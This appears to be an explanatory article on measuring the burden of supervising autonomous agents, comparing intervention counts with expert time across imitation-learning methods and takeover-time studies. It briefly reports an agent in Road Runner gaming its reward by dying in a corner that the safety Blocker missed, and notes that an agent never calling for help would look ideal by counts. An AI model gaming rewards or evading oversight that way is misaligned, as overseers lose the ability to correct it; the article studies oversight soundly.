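# Measuring the human cost of supervising autonomous agents: expert time and the number of interventions

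## What does supervising an autonomous agent ask of a person?

An autonomous agent is a robot or computer program that works through a task by choosing its own actions. Examples include warehouse arms, self-driving taxis and software agents that write code or operate websites. Many work under a supervisor, often called the expert in robotics papers, who watches the agent, answers its questions or takes over from it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argued in *ThriftyDAgger* that even fairly reliable robots will keep meeting new situations in which they have to rely on a person. Supervision therefore continues to take up the person's time, which limits how many agents an organisation can run.

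People who evaluate autonomous agents usually measure the burden of supervision by counting how often someone stepped in. For example, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of the agent system Zafin AIOS on two codebases, reports a mean of 2.9 human interventions per request and a median of 2, which suggests that a minority of requests took many more. These figures don't show whether a typical intervention lasted ten seconds or an hour, or whether anyone had to stay at the screen in between. The alternative is to measure *expert time*, all the time that supervision takes from the supervisor.

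### An hour with one robot

In this invented example, a technician supervises a robot arm that picks cups off a table and hangs them on a rack. During the first half-hour, she stands beside the arm and watches. At minute twelve, she sees the gripper closing in on a cup at a skewed angle. She takes half a minute to pick up the controls and work out how the gripper sits against the handle, then two minutes to steer the cup onto the rack. She spends another half-minute handing back control and checking that the arm carries on sensibly, then returns to watching.

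At the half-hour she switches on an alarm that the arm can sound when it needs help, goes to her desk at the far end of the room and starts on the week's orders. Ten minutes later the alarm goes off. She takes two minutes to save her work, walk over and find two cups jammed together, one minute to pull them apart, and two more to restart the arm, walk back and find her place in the orders. Later a question appears on her screen about which rack the blue cups should go on. She needs half a minute to open the picture and understand the question, half a minute to answer and half a minute to pick up the orders again.

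An *intervention* is one unbroken stretch in which the supervisor corrects the agent, answers it or controls it. The technician intervened three times in the hour. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of software agents that operate websites, defines the term more narrowly as a contiguous run of time steps in which the human is in control. That definition would probably exclude the question about the blue cups. The alarm and the message were each an *expert query*, one request by the agent for an answer, a label or an action. The skewed grasp involved no query, since the technician spotted it herself.

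A *context switch* is one handover of control between agent and supervisor, in either direction. An intervention usually involves two, but there is only one if, for example, a web user takes over and finishes the job alone. The web-agent study tracks such cases with a separate handback rate.

*Switching latency*, written L, is the time that one context switch takes the supervisor. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in switching to the robot. The person has to interrupt the current task, acquire control of the robot and gain enough awareness of the situation to act. For the technician, L was half a minute when she stood beside the arm and two minutes when she came from her desk, so it is not a fixed property of the robot. Papers also define L differently. In *LazyDAgger* it covers a single switch, while in *ThriftyDAgger* it covers the switches in both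 directions, so a value carried from one paper to the other will be off by about a factor of two.

Experimenters can observe something close to the inward switch. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), a robot interrupted people who were working on their own tasks. The study measured interruption lag, the time from the robot's request until the participant started on the robot's task. This lag may overstate the burden on the person, because she can use part of it to finish what she was doing.

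*Active time*, D, is the time the supervisor spends correcting, answering or controlling the agent. *Watching time*, W, is the time she must attend to the agent without acting. Expert time is the sum of watching time, switching time and active time.

| Minutes | Watching | Switching | Active | Expert time | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour (she watches) | 27 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 1 |
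| Second half-hour (the arm calls her) | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Whole hour | 27 | 6 | 3.5 | 36.5 | 3 |

The second half-hour was twice as demanding as the first by number of interventions but less than a quarter as demanding by expert time, and the technician spent 23.5 minutes of it on her own work.

The different demands of supervision can also change independently. In *Easy-IIL*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish passive monitoring from active operation and try to reduce the second. In their system, a program that has copied a single human demonstration does most of the steering a person would otherwise do. They report that the operating burden fell by a factor of nine to ten. A person still monitors the robot arm and steps in when the task is close to failure, so monitoring time can stay about the same even when active time falls that much.

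### Agents that learn from corrections

Much of the evidence on supervision comes from *interactive imitation learning*, in which an agent learns by copying a person who corrects it as it runs. In the standard loop, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a person records some demonstrations, the agent trains on them and attempts the task, and the person steps in when failure is near. The researchers then add the corrections to the training data and retrain the agent. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, separates this corrective feedback from evaluative feedback, where the person only judges how well the agent did. A person can judge the agent without knowing how to do the task but needs that knowledge to correct it, which is one reason the corrector's time is expensive.

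Many of these methods descend from DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to stop errors from compounding. An agent that only copies demonstrations is trained only on situations that a competent expert gets into. After a mistake, it may meet situations that its training data never covered, and so make more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε per step in the expert's own situations, the expected number of errors over T steps can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, that is as many as 10 errors, against 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. DAgger repeats a cycle in which the agent runs, the expert supplies the right action for every state the agent visited, and the agent retrains on all the data collected so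 far. The agent learns from this how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues proved that the error bound then grows only in proportion to T, as long as the expert could get back on course within a few steps of a mistake.

DAgger's expert must label every state. The 2025 survey notes that this expert was usually a program, because relabelling each sample would be too much work for a person, at least in robotics. In the original experiments, a near-optimal planner supplied the labels for the video game Super Mario Bros., though a human supplied them for a racing game.

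Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, tried the method with a human pilot and a small drone that had to avoid trees. While the drone flew itself, the pilot used a joystick to show what it should do, and the researchers recorded these commands without sending them to the drone. Because the drone didn't respond to the joystick, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and reacted late when the drone moved suddenly. To help, the researchers added a line to the video showing roughly where the command would have taken the drone. They also let the pilot label the video afterwards at a third of its speed, which takes three minutes for each minute of flight. The camera sent ten to fifteen images a second, so a minute of flight contains about 600 to 900 states. Counting each label as an expert query would give hundreds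 of queries for three minutes of work, so a query count can overstate the expert's burden as well as understate it.

### Who decides when to step in

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues responded to the labelling problem by giving the person real control. The expert watches the agent run, takes over when they judge that it has entered an unsafe region, steers it back to safety and then returns control. The system records the expert's actions only during these recoveries. In the test car, the expert took over by turning a steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. This kind of supervision is called *human-gated* because the supervisor decides when to intervene.

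People are good at this decision because they can anticipate trouble and adjust as the agent improves. But the supervisor must watch throughout, including the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Kelly and colleagues add that the method does not suit settings where a person cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. Handing back control also takes judgement. The LazyDAgger paper points out that the supervisor has to guess how the robot will behave once it is in charge again.

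In *agent-gated* supervision (robotics papers say "robot-gated"), the agent decides when to call the supervisor, as in the technician's second half-hour. The rule it uses is its *intervention trigger*. Some triggers fire when copies of the agent trained on different samples of the data disagree, which tends to mean the situation is unfamiliar. Others fire when the agent's next action is predicted to differ from the supervisor's. ThriftyDAgger combines unfamiliarity with an estimate of the risk that the task will fail, because a familiar situation can still be delicate, as when a robot moves a fork close to someone's mouth.

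A trigger can fail to call the expert when the agent needs help (a *missed call*) or call when the agent doesn't need it (a *false call*). *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of each from a driving simulator, using a trigger based on the agent's uncertainty. In the missed call, the car in front turned sharply right and the expert judged that the agent needed help, but the uncertainty estimate stayed below the trigger's threshold. In the false call, the estimate rose above the threshold on a curve that the agent could by then handle on its own.

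A false call adds one to the count, makes the supervisor switch context twice, and takes up her time while she checks that nothing is wrong. A missed call adds nothing to the count and takes none of her time at that moment, though the agent may crash or spoil the job. An agent that never calls would therefore have a perfect score. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, makes the same point more mildly, saying that fewer interventions may lower the cost, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task undone. A count of calls is thus hard to interpret without the agent's success rate.

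### Why evaluations report counts

Measures of time have appeared in the literature since at least 2018. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, lists the average number of interventions, the time they require, the ratio of intervention time to autonomous time, and fan-out, the number of agents one person can control effectively. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) includes the mean time to complete an intervention, the response time, and the rates of false positive and false negative interactions, which correspond to false and missed calls. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists teaching time, number of inputs and effort per input as separate measures.

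Counts are more common than time measurements mostly because they are easy to collect. The software that runs an agent already logs each takeover and message, but not when the supervisor started paying attention. *From Experiments to Decisions*, a 2026 study of autonomous coding research, counted the operator's inputs to two coding agents exactly: 444 during a competition and 39 after its deadline. To estimate human effort, however, it had to assume a duration for each type of input and add an estimated reading time. The assumed base duration for an input that merely checked on progress ranged from 15 seconds to three minutes. The inputs also varied widely in kind. A rule-based classifier put 58 of the 483 under design or correction and 57 under monitoring, and seven were mere acknowledgements.

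*RadioActive* (2024), a benchmark for software that outlines structures in medical scans with a user's help, considered replacing a simple count of inputs with one weighted by degrees of freedom, so that a point would count as 3 and a three-dimensional box as 6. It rejected the idea because the weights did not match the user's effort, since a free scribble has far more degrees of freedom than a straight line but is hardly more trouble to draw. It instead used the number of clicks, which it describes as inexact but the most pragmatic estimate available.

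Another reason, in robot learning, is that the supervisor in the experiment is often a program. Cai and colleagues used trained neural networks as their experts, explaining that trials with people take a long time and vary a great deal. A simulated expert has no other work to interrupt and needs no time to understand the situation, so researchers can only count its actions or the steps for which it would have had to be present. Reducing the number of interventions had also become a design goal. When Kelly and colleagues wrote, recent work with human experts had concentrated on reducing their workload by minimising the number of times the agent queried them.

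The choice of measure can change which system seems to need less supervision. Cai and colleagues compared several methods in the driving simulator and allowed each 2,000 steps that required the expert's attention. Within that limit, PVP, a human-gated method, used about 400 expert actions, while their own agent-gated method, AIM, used about 1,900. Measured by expert actions, AIM seems to need almost five times as much supervision as PVP. But PVP's expert had to watch all 2,000 steps, so the two methods required about the same amount of attention. The agent trained with AIM then succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 62% for the agent trained with PVP.

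That accounting also has a gap, which favours the agent-gated methods. For these methods, Cai and colleagues count only the steps on which the expert is in control, which leaves out the time a supervisor busy with something else would need to take over.

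## When does counting interventions give the right answer?

A count of interventions is a fair measure of burden if it rises and falls with the time those interventions take. A formula from *LazyDAgger* shows when it does. Hoque and colleagues define supervisor burden, B, as the expected time that one attempt at a task costs the supervisor:

B = L·C + D

C is the number of context switches in both directions, and D is the number of actions the supervisor performs while in control. The unit of time is the time she needs for one action, so L, the time one switch takes, is also a number of actions. If an action takes five seconds and a switch takes twenty, L is 4.

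In their example, one supervisor takes control ten times for two actions each, which makes 20 switches and 20 actions, or 20L + 20, where L is the time per switch measured in actions. Another takes control twice for ten actions each, which makes 4 switches and the same 20 actions, or 4L + 20. By number of interventions, the first supervisor has five times the burden of the second, but the ratio of their total times depends on L.

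| L | Ten takeovers of two actions | Two takeovers of ten actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 220 | 60 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2,020 | 420 | 4.8 |

The ratio gets close to five only when switching takes up nearly all of the supervisor's time.

The count can also rank two systems wrongly. If the two long takeovers last thirty actions each instead of ten, their total time is 4L + 60, which equals the 20L + 20 for the ten short takeovers when L is 2.5. If switching is quicker than that, the ten short takeovers take less time, although there are five times as many of them. Hoque and colleagues call this break-even value the *cutoff latency*, L*. It is the number of extra actions that the system with fewer switches requires, divided by the number of switches it saves. If that system requires no extra actions, the cutoff is zero and its burden is lower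 however quick the switches are.

If interventions last the same number of actions on average in both systems, say d, then the burden B of N interventions is N(2L + d), which is proportional to the count whatever the value of L. If the averages differ, the count is a good substitute for B only when 2L is much larger than both. In either case, B equals expert time only if nobody has to watch, because the formula has no term for watching time. Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot calls the supervisor and that the task can pause until she takes over.

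### SafeDAgger's trigger

LazyDAgger modifies SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. DAgger needs an expert to label every state, and they developed SafeDAgger to avoid this. Their agent was a neural network that steered and braked a simulated racing car using images from a front camera. The expert was a program that could read the positions and speeds of all the cars directly from the simulator.

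SafeDAgger adds a second network, a classifier that predicts, without consulting the expert, whether the agent's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. The agent drives when the classifier predicts agreement. Otherwise the expert drives, and only the states from those stretches go into the new training data. Zhang and Cho set the threshold at 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, so roughly 20% of the initial training examples counted as unsafe.

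In the simulator, the agent completed its laps with only its initial training, as long as the expert took over whenever the classifier signaled a handover. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic, and both shares fell as training continued.

Zhang and Cho measured the burden on the expert by the number of queries, reasoning that queries are burdensome when the expert is a human driver. Their simulator ran at 30 steps a second, so 900 queries could mean 30 seconds of continuous driving or 900 separate moments spread over an afternoon. Both require the same computation from a program, but a human driver could easily do the first and would find the second impossible. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2020) still used this measure, reporting that its variant of SafeDAgger performed better with the same number of calls to the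 expert.

### Making interventions fewer and longer

SafeDAgger uses the same prediction and the same threshold to call the expert and to return control to the agent. If the predicted disagreement hovers around the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. The classifier also makes mistakes, and one wrong prediction of low disagreement is enough to end an intervention too early.

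LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's rule for calling the supervisor but changes the rule for returning control to the robot. While the supervisor is in control, the robot can compare each of her actions with the one it would have chosen, so it no longer has to predict the difference. It takes back control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. The gap between the two thresholds makes control switch less often, just as a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 switches less often than one with a single setting.

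The other change adds random noise to the supervisor's actions during training. The noise pushes the robot into situations similar to the one that caused the trouble, so the supervisor demonstrates how to recover from more of them. When Hoque and colleagues removed either the noise or the comparison with the supervisor's real actions, the supervisor had to supply fewer actions, but the robot generally learned less well. LazyDAgger thus takes more active time per intervention, but it requires fewer switches and produces better training data.

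The experiment compared the two methods on three simulated bodies that learn to move (HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant) and averaged the results over three runs. The supervisor was a program that had already learned each task by trial and error.

| Task | Reduction in context switches | Cutoff latency, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 79% | 0.0 |
| Walker2D | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant | 46% | 7.6 |

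In HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger had the lower burden for every value of L, so counting interventions ranked the methods correctly. In Ant, LazyDAgger had the lower burden only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions. SafeDAgger used far fewer supervisor actions there, but its agent performed worse than the others, so part of that difference came from too little teaching.

Actions in simulated control are brief. At the 30 steps a second of Zhang and Cho's simulator, the cutoff of 7.6 actions would be about a quarter of a second. Because the supervisor was a program, Hoque and colleagues had to treat L as an unknown. They found how slow a person would have to be for LazyDAgger to save time, but did not measure how slow people are.

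The comparison also leaves out the work of choosing the two thresholds. Hoque and colleagues found suitable values by trial and error, rerunning the experiment for each new value. They acknowledge that this adds to the supervisor's burden, but a count from the final run alone would not include it.

### Folding cloth with a human supervisor

Hoque and colleagues also tested the methods on a physical robot with a human supervisor. The robot had to smooth a crumpled square of fabric, align its corners with the edges of the camera image and fold it into a triangle. When the robot signalled for help, the supervisor viewed the fabric from above on a screen and dragged an arrow from where the robot should grasp the fabric to the point it should pull it towards.

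The robot had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn during the test. The researchers added no noise and set the two thresholds to the same value, so the methods differed only in how the robot decided to take back control. With SafeDAgger, the robot predicted whether it would agree with the supervisor. With LazyDAgger, it compared its own action with what she had just done. Each method had ten trials, and a trial failed if the robot and supervisor together used up 15 actions.

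| Ten trials each | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Context switches | 53 | 21 |
| Supervisor actions | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 108 | 47 |
| Successes | 2 | 8 |
| Burden if L = 1 | 87 | 64 |
| Burden per success if L = 1 | 43.5 | 8 |

LazyDAgger required nine more supervisor actions and saved 32 switches, so the cutoff latency is

L* = (43 − 34) / (53 − 21) = 9/32 ≈ 0.28

LazyDAgger therefore had the lower burden if a switch took more than about a quarter as long as an action. When a switch took as long as an action (L = 1), LazyDAgger reduced the burden by only 26%, although it reduced the number of switches by 60%.

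Dividing the supervisor's time by the number of successes changes the comparison again. At L = 1, each successful fold took 43.5 units of her time with SafeDAgger and 8 with LazyDAgger, a reduction of 82%. Even if switching took no time, LazyDAgger would need less time per success (5.4 units against 17), although its total burden would be higher. The cutoff latency accounts only for the supervisor's total time, so it can favour a system that uses slightly less of it but usually fails. The time per success is uncertain here because SafeDAgger succeeded only twice. A third success would have lowered its figure from 43.5 to 29, which is still well above LazyDAgger's.

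Longer interventions helped because they gave the supervisor more time to get the robot past the difficult stage. With SafeDAgger, she averaged only 1.3 actions per intervention before the robot took over again, which was often too few, and five of the eight failures came from reaching the action limit. With LazyDAgger, she averaged about four. The other three SafeDAgger failures and both LazyDAgger failures happened because the robot didn't call her when it needed help. Both methods used the same rule for calling her, so a better rule for handing back control could not prevent these failures.

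### How long people take to step in

L is the average time a supervisor takes to switch into the agent's situation and then back to their own work. The best evidence on the first switch comes from automated driving, where researchers have timed how long drivers take to resume control of a car.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies' 520 average takeover times, from 4,556 participants, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

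Some of this variation reflects what the driver was doing. In comparisons within the same study, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers who had to monitor the road took 2.14 seconds to take over, while those whose car let them do other things took 2.80, but these figures come from different studies that also differed in other ways. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, so one measurement from a newcomer would probably overstate an experienced supervisor's latency.

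Takeover time also depends on how long drivers think they have. The averages were 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in ones with little urgency. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they could surely have acted sooner. Takeover time, like interruption lag, can therefore overstate the burden on the person.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), who reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, warn that takeover times in simulators and real cars can differ substantially. For real cars, they cite 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, for which they calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds. They also note that takeover times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than average. A safety engineer has to allow for those slow drivers. The mean is the right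 figure for estimating total expert time, because multiplying it by the number of switches gives the total, whereas a median would leave out much of the effect of the slow cases.

Zhang and Cho ran one version of SafeDAgger that predicted disagreement a second in advance, and they considered this enough to make the method realistic to deploy. According to the meta-analysis, an average driver would need more than two seconds just to begin to act.

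People also need time to regain control after they begin to act. In the simulator experiment *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, or about seven seconds in all. The second stage took up to 21.2 seconds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls this later phase stabilisation and describes an earlier study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. An evaluator can count stabilisation as either switching time or active time, but not both.

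A driver who takes over from an automated car is already sitting in it, facing the road. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness*, argue that someone who takes over a vehicle remotely has a significantly different awareness of the situation from a driver inside it. A technician who walks from her desk to a stalled robot arm is in a different situation from both. Takeover times measured in cars are therefore a weak guide to how long other supervisors take.

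Another difficulty is that the situation may change while the supervisor is away. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, asked people to follow five red dots among seven black ones as they all moved on a screen. In some trials, arithmetic problems hid the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while they kept moving. The dots were all black when they reappeared, and participants had to pick out the five they had been following. Among the 110 people analysed, those with better working memory chose more accurately after interruptions of all three lengths, and those who were better at visual search resumed faster, but only after the interruptions of 15 and 30 seconds.

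This pattern suggests that people rely more on looking around to rebuild their picture of the scene after a longer absence. LazyDAgger assumes that the task can pause, which probably keeps L down because, unlike traffic, a piece of fabric stays as the robot left it.

### How long people take to return to their own work

Experiments differ widely on how long people take to switch back to a task after an interruption. In the laboratory experiment *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people performed a simple task with several short steps. An interruption slowed their next step by about half a second, or by 0.64 seconds when it came at the worst point. The length of the interruption made no significant difference.

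Office work looks very different in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007). Iqbal and Horvitz used software to log 2,267 hours of computer activity over two weeks by 27 people, including programmers, researchers and managers. They recorded what happened when an email or instant message arrived, and treated the message as the cause of any switch to the messaging program within 15 seconds.

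| After an immediate response | Email | Instant message |
|---|---|---|
| Until first return to any suspended program | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time until work resumed | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |

The times in the first row are averages over immediate and delayed responses, which Iqbal and Horvitz found to be similar. They counted work as resumed once the person had spent more than 15 seconds in the suspended program.

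These 11 to 17 minutes are best treated as an upper limit on the delay that a call from an agent might cause, not as L itself. People often moved between several programs before returning to their task, and some of that activity was presumably useful work. The standard deviation for email was over 27 minutes, so a few very long absences may account for much of the average. The study also had no comparison group working without alerts, and its participants said that they habitually broke off to check their email anyway. The half-second from the laboratory is closer to a lower limit.

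### Putting these times into the formula

To compare the measured times with the cutoff latency, we have to convert the times into actions. If each action in the fabric task takes ten seconds, including the time to look at the image, drag the arrow and let the robot move, the cutoff latency of 0.28 corresponds to 2.8 seconds per switch. The table applies several switching times to the switches and actions that Hoque and colleagues recorded over the ten trials of each method.

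| Average time per switch | L | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (average driving takeover) | 0.27 | 8.1 min | 8.1 min | none |
| 7 s (driver regains full control) | 0.7 | 11.9 min | 9.6 min | 19% |
| 2 min (technician comes from her desk) | 12 | 112 min | 49 min | 56% |
| 11 min (office worker resumes after a message) | 66 | 9.8 hours | 4 hours | 60% |

A supervisor who switches as quickly as an average driver would save no total time with LazyDAgger, although it would interrupt her 60% less often. Counting interventions comes close to the right answer only when switching takes minutes. When actions last a fraction of a second, however, counting switches would rank the two methods correctly for almost any human supervisor. At 30 steps a second, a driver's 2.72-second switch lasts about 80 actions, far above all three simulated cutoffs.

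The last row also shows a limit of the formula. Nobody would spend almost ten hours helping a robot with ten attempts to fold a cloth, because it would be easier to stay beside it. SafeDAgger's robot performed only about four actions for each intervention. At ten seconds an action, the supervisor would have about 40 seconds before the next call, which is too little time to walk back to her desk and settle into other work.

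Suppose the ten attempts happen at different times of day and the technician needs two minutes for each switch. With SafeDAgger, she could come over at the start of each attempt and stay until the end. That would take 64 minutes, 40 walking and 24 beside the robot, instead of the 112 minutes the formula gives. With LazyDAgger, waiting at her desk for a call would still be quicker, taking 49 minutes compared with 55 if she stayed for each attempt. If she chose the quicker option with each method, LazyDAgger would reduce her time by only 23%, although it reduced the number of switches by 60%.

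## What does the count miss when someone must watch throughout?

Adding watching time, W, to Hoque and colleagues' burden formula, L·C + D, gives the full cost for a supervisor who has to notice the trouble herself:

expert time = W + L·C + D

This sum extends the formula in the LazyDAgger paper but does not appear there. Its terms must all be in the same unit, either seconds or agent steps, and no moment may count twice. When one person watches the whole session, the three terms add up to its length, however often she steps in.

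### Rare mistakes take long to collect

Suppose the agent makes a mistake that needs correction on a fraction p of its steps. The supervisor then watches an average of 1/p steps per mistake, so collecting n corrections takes about n/p watched steps. The number of interventions is n regardless of p.

| Steps that need correction | Interventions | Steps watched | Time at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
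| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 2.8 hours |

An agent that learns from its corrections moves down this table as it improves. The supervisor watches longer before each new correction, but the intervention log shows only that interventions are becoming rarer. The calculation assumes that p is constant and that each correction takes a single step. Longer corrections add active time but do not shorten the wait for the next mistake.

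In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an estimate of this kind from their own hours of watching. They wanted an agent to learn Atari games without ever causing a "catastrophe", an outcome that the human overseer had ruled out from the start. For the test in Pong, they invented a rule that the paddle must not move close to the bottom of the screen. Two members of the team acted as overseers. They slowed the game down, watched every frame and blocked any move that was about to break the rule. Their decisions were then used to train a classifier, the Blocker, which took over the blocking so that the person could stop watching.

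Saunders and colleagues break down the overseer's time as follows:

human time = t × ρ × N

Here t is the person's average time to process one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. Since ρ is 1/p, this is the n/p rule multiplied by t. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours of human time.

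The ratio ρ was that low only because the untrained agent kept trying the forbidden move. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the move and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, they would have had to watch around the clock for 110 days, or about 330 eight-hour shifts, to get the same 120 examples, and the intervention count would still have been 120.

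Saunders and colleagues also considered preventing falls from ledges in a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge. They estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee them. An agent that learns from less experience would reach the ledges sooner. But they point out that it can also increase the human time needed, because it quickly stops attempting catastrophes and so provides fewer examples of them per hour.

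Some expert time involves no intervention, so a count of blocked moves misses it. In the game Road Runner, the agent learned to earn more points by dying in a corner at the top of the screen, where an early version of the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on their 20,000 training frames, and after retraining, the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

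### What people do while they watch

HG-DAgger is still the standard example of human-gated supervision, and Gao and colleagues use it to introduce the approach in their 2026 survey. Kelly and colleagues compared it with DAgger by plotting the agent's driving performance against the number of expert labels. Both methods started with an agent trained on 10,000 labels and added 2,000 in each of five rounds.

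Collecting 2,000 labels takes 2,000 steps in DAgger, but HG-DAgger also needs all the steps that the expert spent watching. On a graph with labels on the horizontal axis, the two methods appear to take the same amount of expert time. In the last round, HG-DAgger collected fewer than 2,000 labels because the agent had become good at avoiding unsafe situations without help.

Kelly and colleagues also tested HG-DAgger on a real car with simulated obstacles. The agent trained with HG-DAgger never collided or left the road, while the DAgger agent collided once and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had little test data. A safety driver monitored the car at all times while the expert used a second steering wheel. The experiment took two people's time, and the label count covers only part of the expert's.

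*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports how much of a session people spend acting. In its method, PVP, the person watches and holds down a button to take over. PVP assigns a value of +1 to what the person does and −1 to the action the agent would have taken instead. It then spreads these values to the steps where the person let the agent drive, so the agent also learns from those steps, which HG-DAgger discards.

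Peng and colleagues compared PVP with HG-DAgger and two other human-gated methods, IWR and HACO, in the driving simulator MetaDrive. A real person supervised each run.

| Method | Human actions | Steps watched | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 14% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |

PVP needed 63% fewer human actions than HG-DAgger, but the person's session was only 22% shorter in steps. Compared with HACO, it needed 24% fewer actions but took the same amount of the person's time. The success rates of the three older methods are less certain than PVP's, because the researchers had too few people to repeat those runs as often.

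In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a person supervised an agent training with PVP for 16 minutes and took control for 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. If the steps came at an even pace, the person drove for about one minute and watched for the other fifteen. Peng and colleagues assume that people stay attentive throughout training, and list this assumption as a limitation.

Peng and colleagues also asked participants how stressful each method was, on a scale where 5 means the least stress. HACO scored 2.3 and HG-DAgger 3.2, so HACO was more stressful even though its supervisors performed only half as many actions. PVP scored 4.7. Peng and colleagues attribute the stress to jittery driving and sudden moves that the person had to correct at once. One hour of watching can be much more stressful than another, and expert time does not capture this difference any better than a count does.

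The user study of Easy-IIL, the system in which a program does most of the steering, gives another hint that watching takes effort. Zhang and colleagues had ten people rate their workload from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire. For hanging a cup on a rack, the average rating was 62.5 with the most comfortable of the older methods and 28.8 with Easy-IIL, and the drops were similar on the other three tasks. Ratings fell by a little over half, while the share of human actions fell by a factor of nine to ten. The watching that remained may explain part of the difference, though a rating half as high doesn't necessarily mean half the effort.

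### How AIM learns when to call

The hours spent watching can also produce the data for an intervention trigger. Kelly and colleagues recorded how uncertain the agent was each time the expert took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a danger threshold. In simulation, the trained agent collided about 12 times less often when it started from situations below the threshold than from those above it. They suggested that a later system could use this measure to switch control automatically.

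AIM, the adaptive intervention mechanism of Cai and colleagues, learns its trigger from the expert's actions instead of the agent's uncertainty. The trigger is a neural network, called a *proxy Q-function*, that scores an action in a given situation. A high score means the expert would probably step in. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The proxy version uses the expert's behaviour in place of a reward.

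The network learns from every situation in which the expert has acted. The expert's own action gets a target score of −1, because nobody would interrupt an agent that did the same. The action that the agent would now take gets a target of +1, but only if it differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance, ε. Training minimises the average squared distance from these targets:

(Q(s, expert's action) + 1)² + f · (Q(s, agent's action) − 1)²

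In this formula, s is the situation, and f is 1 if the two actions differ by more than ε and 0 if they don't. PVP uses similar labels with the signs reversed to teach the agent what to do.

These targets cover only situations in which the expert acted, so a second part of the training pulls each step's score towards 0.99 times the highest score available at the next step. This raises the scores of steps that lead towards trouble, which lets the agent call the expert before it makes the mistake. When Cai and colleagues removed this part of the training, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 57%.

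The +1 targets depend on what the agent would do now, so they disappear wherever it has learned to act like the expert. A trigger based on uncertainty doesn't depend on whether the agent acts like the expert, so it can fail to fire in a familiar situation that the agent always gets wrong.

Two thresholds turn the scores into handovers:

- The agent calls when the score of its next action exceeds β. AIM sets β so that 5% of the scores exceed it, taken over the situations that the agent has met while driving itself, and keeps updating it during training.
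- The expert keeps control until the squared difference between her action and the agent's is no more than ε. AIM sets ε to the average squared difference over the situations in which the expert has acted.

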